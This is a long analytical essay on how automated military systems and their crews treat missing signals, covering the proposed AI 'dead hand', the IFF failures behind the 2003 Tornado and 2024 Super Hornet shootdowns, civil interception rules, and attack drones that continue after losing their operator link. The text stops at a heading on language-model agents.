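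In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time a president would have to recognise an attack and respond. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses chosen in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" fast enough to respond in the time available.

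Despite the title, the proposed system differs from Perimeter most importantly in when it would act. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and the loss of headquarters. A system meant to respond before an attack lands would have to act on warning data before either had happened, so it would give up the delay that is the best argument for a dead hand. It would also have to handle the warning sensors themselves going quiet, as they seemed to in 1961. Nobody could train it on real nuclear attacks, because there have been almost none, while there have been many false alarms.

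The replies were mostly hostile. Luke O'Brien answered in the same publication that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue", and Matt Field criticised the idea in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that he strongly favoured military AI but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Lowther and McGiffin are right that decision times are short, but American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington, so the president does not have to fire within minutes to be able to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin renewed their case in 2024.

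Official policy has instead favoured human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress wrote into the annual defence act that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then.

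Perimeter as Yarynich described it would satisfy the promise in the Lima statement, since a person in the bunker makes the decision, even if everything that person knows comes from automatic sensors and a dead communications line. The American, British and French promise is stricter because it also covers the actions that inform the decision. Read literally, it would require a person to check both the finding that headquarters is gone and the order that follows.

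## Friendly aircraft that did not answer: the Tornado of 2003 and the Super Hornet of 2024

When an approaching aircraft does not answer a radio query, air-defence crews face a more ordinary silence than the loss of a national headquarters. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that had not answered, killing both men on board. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two fighters from its own strike group and destroyed one. People decided to fire in both cases, but they relied on automated systems for most of what they knew about the target.

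### How the question and answer work

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified replies automatically. IFF has five modes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry into the Tornado. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4 is encrypted, and its transponder stays silent unless the signal is valid, so that an enemy can't use it to detect the aircraft. American forces have since moved to a newer encrypted system, Mode 5.

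IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can have many causes.

| Cause of the missing reply | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| An enemy aircraft or missile | Other sensors saw it take off or launch from enemy territory |
| A broken transponder, or one switched off | Other friendly units get no reply from this aircraft either, but do from its neighbours |
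| A wrong or expired code in the aircraft | The aircraft still answers in another mode |
| A wrong or missing code in the interrogator | Many friendly aircraft fail to answer in the same mode |
| A faulty interrogator or display | Aircraft already known to be friendly also seem silent |
| Interference, or a wing blocking the antenna | The reply returns when the interference stops or the aircraft turns |

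The best way to check the interrogator is to query an aircraft whose identity is already certain. If a helicopter approaching the ship's own deck doesn't seem to answer, the crew should suspect the equipment before becoming suspicious of the next aircraft. But this test can miss an intermittent fault, because the interrogator may work for the helicopter and fail a minute later.

Crews can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on a reply. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a study for the US Congress, calls this noncooperative identification. It includes comparing an aircraft's speed, route or radar echo with those of known types. Such evidence is most useful when IFF has failed, but a crew that expects missiles may also read an ambiguous flight path as hostile.

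### A fault that the Tornado's crew could not see

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The missile hit it at 17,938 feet at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, just after the pilot had begun his descent. The first aircraft landed safely.

Ground crew tested ZG710's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. The navigator later checked the switches at the proper times, and the board concluded that he had not turned the system off. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission.

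A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not reported a problem or logged a fault. This is weak evidence that ZG710's transponder still worked at take-off, because the unit may never have questioned the aircraft.

The most likely cause was a failure of the transponder's power supply. Investigators found that certain power failures might produce no warning in the cockpit, so the crew could have checked every switch and still believed the system was working. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, but the board found the instructions misleading, and the crew could not have followed them without knowing about the fault.

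According to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*, the Tornado inquiry was not published until QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, had studied the aircraft's IFF. Investigators also had difficulty getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read.

### One minute at the battery

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. It seemed to be coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide what to do. The battery sent the track an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

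The Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles from their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its designers had based the criteria on such missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado starting its descent could meet them. The Ministry of Defence summary says the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

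The silence may therefore have counted twice, if the crew took the missing reply as confirmation of a symbol that already depended on it.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The board thought a better view of surrounding air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with no working IFF.

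The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because its communications were poor. The board treated this as a contributory factor, but the codes would have helped only if ZG710 could still answer in Mode 1. If the power failure had shut down the whole transponder, which seems quite possible, the aircraft would not have answered in any mode.

Waiting longer before firing would have been a better safeguard. The board found that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included too little on false alarms.

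The American investigation was less critical of the crew. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the US military's media service DVIDS, US Central Command blamed a transponder failure for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed the existing rules and procedures. The British board also accepted that the crew had complied with the rules, but it treated the rules themselves as a cause.

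That seems the more useful conclusion. The crew had good reason to think their equipment had detected an anti-radiation missile, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. Punishing them would have left the broad criteria in place for the next battery.

The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended two remedies for the hidden fault. Every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off and get a positive response. Engineers should also modify the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure sets off the cockpit warning. The first remedy is stronger because it tests the whole exchange and does not rely on the broken equipment to report its own failure.

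### What the Defense Science Board found about Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole invasion. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. They also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

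The two aircraft were a large share of Patriot's targets. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of eleven. But friendly fire incidents were rare relative to the coalition's 41,000 sorties and the batteries' millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

Given those numbers, a missing reply was also weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. If, for illustration, one sortie in 200 had flown with a dead transponder, there would have been about 205 silent friendly flights, compared with nine ballistic missiles in the whole campaign. The Patriot software should have started by assuming that nearly everything it detected was friendly.

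The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that Patriot, airborne warning aircraft and naval air-defence systems did not share data nearly as well as people assumed, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. A former air-defence officer writing for the American think tank CNAS (2017) describes it as one of the first US systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. Whichever mode was in use, the operating protocol in Iraq was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board, and the operators had learned to trust the software.

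In the Tornado case, this trust mattered more than the formal division of labour between crew and computer. The crew launched the missile, but the computer had supplied the label, and with one minute to decide and poor communications, the crew had little independent evidence for rejecting it.

The task force recommended more oversight and control by operators, and safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. It also acknowledged that the engineers had automated so much because a battery under heavy missile attack may need to respond faster than its crew can deliberate. But during the invasion of Iraq there were few missiles among many aircraft, so an extra check would rarely have caused a delay that mattered and could have saved a friendly crew.

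The second aircraft, an American F/A-18, fits the pattern less well. Patriot classified it as a ballistic missile, not an anti-radiation missile. A transponder reply might have exposed the error, but a false missile track is incorrect data rather than silence. The task force often lacked enough data to establish exact causes.

### The Gettysburg's failing identification systems

In December 2024 the fault lay with the ship that asked the question. The Gettysburg commanded air and missile defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships with missiles and drones. Three systems normally helped it tell friendly aircraft from incoming weapons:

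- IFF, including the encrypted Mode 5;
- Link 16, a radio network through which friendly aircraft automatically report who and where they are;
- Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.

All three had known problems when the ship deployed, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the Navy's investigation. In the week before the shooting, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 "casualties" a day. A Navy manual uses that word only for faults that a crew cannot correct within 48 hours. Eleven a day seems too many for that definition, so the log was probably counting shorter interruptions, though there should have been none of those either.

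The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators as saying that the display sometimes showed old IFF data, left out Mode 5 replies, or failed to match IFF data with CEC tracks. Some of these faults produced a blank, which a careful operator might notice, but old data is more dangerous because it looks like a working feed.

*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that Link 16 was down on the night of the shooting from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Universal Time. It had therefore been back for more than two hours when the ship fired. The investigators still listed a problem with the position reports among the ship's deficiencies, so the link's return may have made those reports look more trustworthy than they were.

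The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The ship's crew had received only a few printed slides from the briefing on that day's strike, and these left out the plan for the fighters that would defend the group.

### Who knew about the faults

Several people on the ship had noticed frequent IFF problems. In the five hours before the shooting, there were five IFF failures and resets that nobody reported up the chain of command, even though the strike group's standing orders called for fully working IFF on every American unit. According to Shukla, strike group commanders therefore did not know the state of the ship's IFF. Air Force Times describes a longer series of failures that the group had left essentially unaddressed. Both accounts may be true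 if commanders knew of a general problem but not of that night's failures.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over the consoles while the fighters were returning and that, unlike some of their colleagues, the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. They saw the jets as unknown contacts.

A repaired system could have failed again that night, but a handover note about the failures would have removed most of the danger. Operators who knew that their IFF kept failing would have had little reason to treat a missing reply as suspicious. These operators believed it was working, so they took the missing reply as evidence about the aircraft.

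### From detection to the second missile

By 23:23 Universal Time the crew had spent hours defending the group against a Houthi response that came sooner than expected. The captain had been surprised to learn that jets from the strike were now helping with air defence. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but some defensive fighters, refuelling aircraft and the early-warning plane were still in the air.

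The ship then detected two incoming F/A-18F Super Hornets and misidentified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. At 23:24 the ship announced over the radio that it was engaging, and fired its first missile. It fired a second at the trailing jet about 40 seconds later.

The lead jet was passing through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew first assumed the missile was aimed at a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and rescuers recovered both. The second crew switched on their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

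Others in the strike group had correct information. According to Air Force Times, the group's legal officer saw friendly markings at 23:25 on a track that the Gettysburg had identified as a missile. Someone also called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

The strike group operated under "command by negation", which lets a subordinate commander act as announced unless a superior objects, so silence counts as consent. The Gettysburg announced its engagement and fired within the same minute, leaving almost no time for an objection. Shukla argues that the arrangement suits forces whose systems all work, and that known faults in IFF and data links called for tighter control. The argument is strong because a superior can object only if the message arrives and someone can check it against a reliable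 tactical picture.

### How the investigators divided the blame

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The summary does not mention equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) also stresses training and the performance of crews and commanders.

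The investigation itself gives more weight to equipment. Its central finding on the captain cites the condition of the ship's IFF and data links and the watch team's weak proficiency, but concludes that he could have understood and mitigated both problems. As quoted by Task & Purpose, the investigation found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" but "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he too had failed to assess the total risk.

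A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", not only cruisers, and another said the service had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system on these ships. If many ships had the fault and only the Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft, that suggests the crew's performance explains much of the difference. But other crews may have avoided the same accident only because they never faced a similarly unlucky combination of circumstances.

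The emphasis on the captain is justified because, according to The Washington Times, he had "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly. But a summary that leaves out the equipment gives other captains no reason to ask whether their own IFF works.

### Absent data and wrong data

| | Tornado, 2003 | Super Hornet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data that was absent | The aircraft's IFF reply; the battery's Mode 1 codes; a full picture of the air traffic | Reliable IFF and Link 16 data on the ship; full radar coverage before the engagement; the plan for the defensive fighters |
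| Data or beliefs that were wrong | The anti-radiation missile symbol | The belief that IFF and Link 16 worked; the belief that all friendly aircraft had landed; the identification as cruise missiles |
| What could have exposed the error | An IFF check after take-off; a few more seconds of tracking | A report of the faults at the shift change; a call to the carrier |

Missing data was decisive in the Tornado case, since the British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Without that reply, the aircraft was misclassified because the criteria were broad. On the Gettysburg, false beliefs contributed more than missing data. The missing data left the jets "unknown", and the crew decided they were missiles only because of further mistakes.

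The two incidents call for different remedies. A better cockpit warning might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Super Hornets, because the faulty equipment was on the ship.

### Three American fighters over Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake during an Iranian attack and that the cause was under investigation.

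No published finding shows that an IFF problem or a lost link contributed to the loss of three US F-15Es in Kuwait. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (2026) reported on 24 September that public information did not yet fully explain the misidentification. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who blame at least one Kuwaiti fighter. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises the question of whether all three jets failed to reply or the other side failed to recognise their replies.

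If IFF was involved, one shared cause, such as a wrong code in all three jets or a fault in the shooter's equipment, would be more plausible than three separate transponder failures. But The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* points out that the engagement took place within visual range. That makes a missing electronic reply a less satisfying explanation.

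### When an airliner stops answering

Airliners stop answering air traffic control fairly often, usually because the crew has missed a change of frequency or a radio has failed. Controllers try other frequencies and ask nearby pilots to call the airliner. If that doesn't work, a government may send fighters to look. A pilot whose radio has failed can also report the failure to controllers by setting the transponder to code 7600.

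Under international rules, silence is not permission to fire. Article 3 bis of the Convention on International Civil Aviation bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. If they intercept one, they must not endanger the people on board. The article preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence, so it does not rule out force in every case. Governments adopted it in 1984, a year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people.

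Under Annex 2 to the convention, the Rules of the Air, states should intercept civil aircraft only as a last resort. An interception should normally be limited to identifying the aircraft, unless it needs help returning to its route, leaving prohibited airspace or landing. The annex also sets out visual signals that work without a radio. For example, an interceptor rocks its wings to tell the other pilot to follow, and the other pilot rocks back to show he has understood. The intercepted crew should also try to make contact on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz.

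A close look can show why an aircraft is silent. On 14 August 2005 two Greek F-16s intercepted a Helios Airways Boeing 737 that was not answering its radio. One of the fighter pilots saw an empty captain's seat and a co-pilot slumped over the controls. The aircraft had failed to pressurise, and the crew had lost consciousness. The pilots could not save the 121 people on board, but they had strong evidence of an accident and did not fire.

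Visual identification can also fail. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq got no valid IFF reply from two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, which were using the wrong Mode 1 code for that area. The silence led the pilots to expect an enemy before they looked. They flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot both down, killing 26 people.

The peacetime procedure also depends on having enough time. An airliner flying at 480 knots takes 25 minutes to cover 200 nautical miles, long enough for fighters to reach it if they are ready nearby. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide cannot send anyone to look at an incoming missile, so it can use only the independent evidence already within reach. The Gettysburg's crew could have got such evidence from a short voice call to the carrier, whose controllers had already heard from the lead jet.

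## Drones that continue an attack after losing their operator

When an attack drone loses its radio link, it does what its makers or operators chose beforehand, and many of the drones Ukraine now uses continue the attack. Such a drone can hit a target without any person or software deciding what the silence means, unlike in Kuwait, where the Patriot crew treated a missing reply as a sign that the aircraft was hostile.

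### What a drone can do when its link drops

A drone's designers have about seven basic fallbacks to choose from.

| Fallback | What must still work on board | Harm if the link failed for an innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Land at once | Flight controls and a way to measure height | The drone comes down in water, on a road or in enemy hands |
| Return to base | Navigation, a stored home position and enough fuel or battery | The mission fails, and the drone may hit an obstacle on the way back |
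| Circle and wait | Navigation and fuel | The drone wastes fuel and gives enemy gunners an easy target |
| Self-destruct | A destruct charge and its trigger | The owner loses the drone, and debris may injure people below |
| Continue the planned route | Navigation and a stored route | The drone flies on into airspace that the operator would now avoid |
| Finish an attack on a chosen target | Camera, tracking software, steering and warhead | The drone hits something that the operator would have spared |
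| Search for a new target | All of the above, plus software that recognises and ranks targets | The drone hits something that nobody chose |

Designers can combine these fallbacks. A drone might circle for a minute in case the link returns, then fly home if it doesn't. Circling always needs a second fallback because the fuel will run out.

The harm also depends on what the drone carries. An unarmed camera drone that continues along its route is fairly harmless, but a drone with a warhead that explodes on contact finishes an attack if its route ends at a building.

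The cases in the last two rows look alike from the ground, but legal and policy limits treat them very differently because a person has chosen the target in only one of them. Drones that search for targets without an operator predate the present war in Ukraine. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch, as InternetUA's *Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль і вразив її* (2026) notes.

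A drone with advanced guidance doesn't have to continue after losing its link. Blaze, an interceptor made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, uses radar and computer vision to lock on to a target and chase it after a person has confirmed the engagement. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, Blaze destroys itself if the link breaks. An enemy drone may therefore get through when a link fails.

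### Target lock, from the operator's mark to impact

Many Ukrainian drones use a function called target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies battlefield lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described it to Business Insider in 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. The operator flies the drone towards the target and watches its video. Some drones can fly this leg themselves by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite maps.
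2. The operator identifies a target and marks it for the camera and the guidance software.
3. The software follows the marked object from one image to the next and corrects the drone's course towards it.
4. If the video or command link fails, the software keeps steering.
5. The drone reaches the target and its warhead explodes. Without a link, the operator doesn't see what it hit.

El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* and the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал describe the same procedure, but both rely on the Business Insider interview, as UNIAN does. A Norwegian article, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), provides some separate support, reporting that people still fly the drones by hand and that neural networks steer the last stretch.

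Manufacturers divide the work between operator and drone in different ways. On the LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, in the final phase the operator controls only the speed. The Fourth Law sells a guidance module that fits several types of drone. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June that one company had automated 95% of an interceptor's engagement cycle. The other 5% includes choosing the target and ordering the attack, so the figure doesn't measure how much control people have kept.

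A tracker can also fail after the operator has marked the right target. If two similar trucks pass each other in smoke, the software may start following the wrong one. An operator with a working link can see the switch and correct it, but if the link has been lost, the drone will continue towards the second truck.

### A dive that breaks its own link

Ukraine wants target lock mainly because of Russian jamming, but a drone's own attack manoeuvres can also cut the link to its operator. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. According to UNIAN, a steep dive or a violent manoeuvre sometimes makes the terminal's antenna lose the satellite.

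President Zelenskyy described another cause on 19 October 2026, saying that Starlink equipment and its military version, Starshield, were cutting out on different parts of the front at speeds of 130 to 161 kilometres per hour. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns* reports that this restricted the use of medium-range attack drones and interceptors. The report gives no technical explanation, but jamming seems an unlikely cause because there is no obvious reason for it to take effect at the same speeds in different places.

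A drone with target lock continues its attack in all these cases, and knowing why contact was lost would not change that. Its software needs to detect only that commands have stopped, and may not need even that, because it was already steering the drone before the link failed.

A diving drone tends to lose its link to the operator in the last seconds of the attack, just when its camera gets the closest view of the target and a person could best tell an ambulance from an army truck.

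### How silence removes the human check

None of these drones determines why the signal was lost before acting, so none treats the silence as hostile. A drone with target lock carries out an earlier human decision, and the silence only removes the operator's chance to reverse it. A port battery that fired because its radar had gone quiet would instead have misread the silence as the start of an attack.

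Both errors can cause an unwanted explosion, but they need different remedies. A better way to tell jamming from a fault could stop the battery from firing, but it would not make the drone safer, because the drone's fallback doesn't depend on why it lost contact. Making the drone safer requires changing that fallback or limiting how long and how far the drone may continue alone.

A drone with target lock attacks unless its operator stops it. This is close to the "command by negation" on the Gettysburg, except that once the link is lost, the operator can no longer stop the attack. American bombers in 1961 would instead have turned back if they had lost their link.

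The harm done by drones that continue after losing their links depends on how often operators would have called off the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 drones lose their links after operators have marked their targets, and that operators who can still see the target call off 2% of attacks. About eight of the 400 drones will then hit something the operator would have spared. If all 400 had abandoned their attacks, Ukraine would have avoided those eight strikes but lost 392 that its operators still wanted, so it is understandable that an army under attack lets the drones continue.

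The trade-off gets worse the further the drone flies without its operator. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres reaches its target in 18 seconds. From five kilometres it takes three minutes, long enough for a car to drive up or for soldiers to surrender.

The calculation also assumes that lost links and called-off attacks are unrelated, but they may be related. Troops run jammers to protect themselves, and these jammers may cut the link to a drone from their own side that has strayed towards them, just when its operator would most want to stop it.

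Some missiles come closer to treating interference as hostile. A missile in "home-on-jam" mode steers towards the source of the jamming. It responds to a strong signal rather than to silence, but it treats whoever is transmitting as the target and could follow a friendly jammer just as well.

### How often the drones hit

Armies want drones that can continue an attack without an operator because ordinary drones often fail to reach their targets. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which operators steer by live video, failed to do so. The rate varied with the part of the front and the operator's skill.

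Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote the following month that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful engagements from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If that is right, a unit needs one or two drones for a target that used to take eight or nine.

I would be wary of the size of that improvement.

No published trial appears to have compared the same crews attacking the same kinds of target with and without the software, and the best units may get the best drones. The figures also count only hits on intended targets. The most important number for this hazard is how often drones that have lost their link hit something else, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate of it.

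### Operation Spiderweb

The best-known claim that drones finished an attack without their operators concerns Operation Spiderweb. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. One base was in Irkutsk, 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine, and another was near Murmansk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Remote pilots in Ukraine launched the drones.

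The SBU said that some drones lost their signal in flight and switched to artificial intelligence, following a preplanned route. According to its account, quoted by the defence publisher Janes, the drones' warheads went off automatically when they touched their designated targets. The SBU did not say how many drones this involved or which aircraft they hit.

Outside sources give some support to part of the claim. The drones used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that can fly a stored route without a pilot. Janes saw that capability in a published image of the control screen. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) also credits ArduPilot with keeping drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal, but says the full details were not yet known.

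The evidence for automatic attacks is weaker. Reports suggest the SBU trained image-recognition software on old aircraft in Ukraine of the same types as the targets, so that the drones could find the planes' weak spots. But Janes thought operators probably took manual control near the targets. An SBU source told Kyiv Post that people operated the drones remotely in real time. The head of the SBU, Vasyl Maliuk, said each operator had a specific aircraft to attack and a model of the terrain around it, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

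These accounts are compatible if operators flew most of the drones and the software took over for a few. Video can't show whether that happened, because a drone stops sending video when it loses its link. Even so, 24 Канал later reported as fact that drones had lost their signal and struck their targets automatically.

It is also unclear what could have cut the links. The technology site dev.ua reports that each drone had a modem that connected over the mobile-phone network, with a considerable delay. Yaniv Benbenisti, president of the Israeli counter-drone company D-FEND Solutions, told Scripps News that the trucks provided stable communications. If a truck relayed the signal for all its drones, one fault in the truck could have disconnected them together, without any Russian jamming. If each drone used its own modem, a crowded or damaged mobile network might have done the same.

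Ukraine's claims about the damage are easier to check. The SBU said the drones struck 41 aircraft, according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*. Two American officials told Reuters that the United States estimated that up to 20 were hit, including about 10 destroyed. Commercial satellite images showed wrecked bombers at the bases near Irkutsk and Murmansk. So the attack succeeded, though perhaps on half the scale Ukraine claimed.

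Zelenskyy said that the operation used 117 drones. That is about three drones for each aircraft hit on the Ukrainian count, or six on the American one. Several drones may have hit the same aircraft, so neither ratio is a true hit rate. The ratios also don't separate the drones that lost their links from the rest.

The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. If Ukraine's leaders had called off the attack after launch, for example because of a sudden ceasefire, any drone already flying without a link could still have hit part of Russia's nuclear force. Russia would have had no way to know that Ukraine had called off the attack.

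### A Swedish drone that chose its own target

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range at Karlskoga in Sweden and found several objects. Its software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone belonged to a BAE Systems Bofors programme for cheap loitering munitions, weapons that search an area before they attack. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software.

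People had set the drone's limits. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, someone also pressed a button to start the mission, which took less than 320 seconds, including about 200 for reconnaissance.

The connection stayed up for the whole exercise, and a pilot stood by who could have stepped in but didn't. Tom's Hardware writes that the mission needed no communication, which is consistent with this because the software didn't use the link. The demonstration therefore showed that the drone could select and attack a target with its onboard computer, but not how it would behave if the link failed halfway through.

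Most of the public evidence comes from Scaleout, which has a product to sell. InternetUA points out that BAE's press release about the event didn't mention the strike.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes what appears to be a separate test with a different aircraft. If the drone's camera loses sight of a target, the drone flies to the target's last recorded position and keeps searching. It resumes the chase once the software detects the target again with enough confidence. If a higher-priority target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval.

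That design needs no timeout on the operator's link, because the drone pursues its target in the same way whether or not the radio works. It shares its detections with the ground station when the radio works and stores them for later when it fails. With target lock, losing the link removes a human check that was there a moment earlier, whereas this design never included one in the pursuit. A mistake is also harder to contain, because the drone can switch targets as well as follow one.

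Tom's Hardware also describes a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force in which Scaleout did cut a link on purpose. One computer was at an air base and another was in a laboratory in Uppsala. The testers degraded the Uppsala connection, then cut it. The computer there kept analysing images at full speed and saved its detections. When the link returned, it sent a heartbeat, then urgent alerts, then routine data.

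This is a sensible way to handle a blackout, since the heartbeat shows the other end that the computer is alive before anyone has to interpret its backlog. But the Uppsala computer had no weapon, and the strike Scaleout described relied on a working link. Scaleout has therefore not described the dangerous case, which is a strike with a broken link.

Scaleout also describes software that sends updated detection models to drones in the field. A drone without a link can't receive these updates. This hardly matters for an unarmed camera drone, but an armed one could keep using a model after someone has found a fault in it, or attack after someone has withdrawn permission.

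### How an opponent can use a predictable fallback

An opponent who knows what a drone does when it loses its link can trigger that behavior by jamming the link. Iran claims to have done this in 2011 to an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone.

Iran announced in early December of that year that it had the aircraft, and then showed it on television, apparently almost intact. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot. He said they had then fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan.

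American officials said their operators had lost control of the drone and blamed a malfunction. The aircraft's good condition fits Iran's account, since an uncontrolled crash would normally do much more damage. However, a drone can come down fairly gently after a fault, and the Iranians covered its underside when they displayed it, so any damage there was hidden. Military satellite-navigation signals are encrypted and much harder to imitate than civilian ones, and the United States has not said which signals the drone relied on after losing its link.

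In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to mislead a small civilian helicopter drone. Their test made part of Iran's account more plausible, but it relied on unencrypted civilian signals, so it doesn't show that Iran could have misled an RQ-170. The account remains possible but unproven.

The weakness is real even if Iran was only lucky. A drone that lands when it loses its link may be captured, and one that flies home may lead an observer to its base. If drones always abandon their attacks when they lose the link, the enemy has a reason to jam constantly. Programming them to continue removes that reason, but it lets anyone who can jam the link take the operator out of the decision. A third party that wanted a clash between two states could jam a drone near a border so that it continued its attack without the operator.

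Designers can make a drone harder to capture by having it compare its satellite position with other evidence, such as its own motion sensors or the ground below. They could also vary what the drone does after losing contact so that an enemy can't predict it, but its own side still needs to know what to expect, especially if the drone is armed and flying over friendly troops.

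## Language-model agents that met missing information

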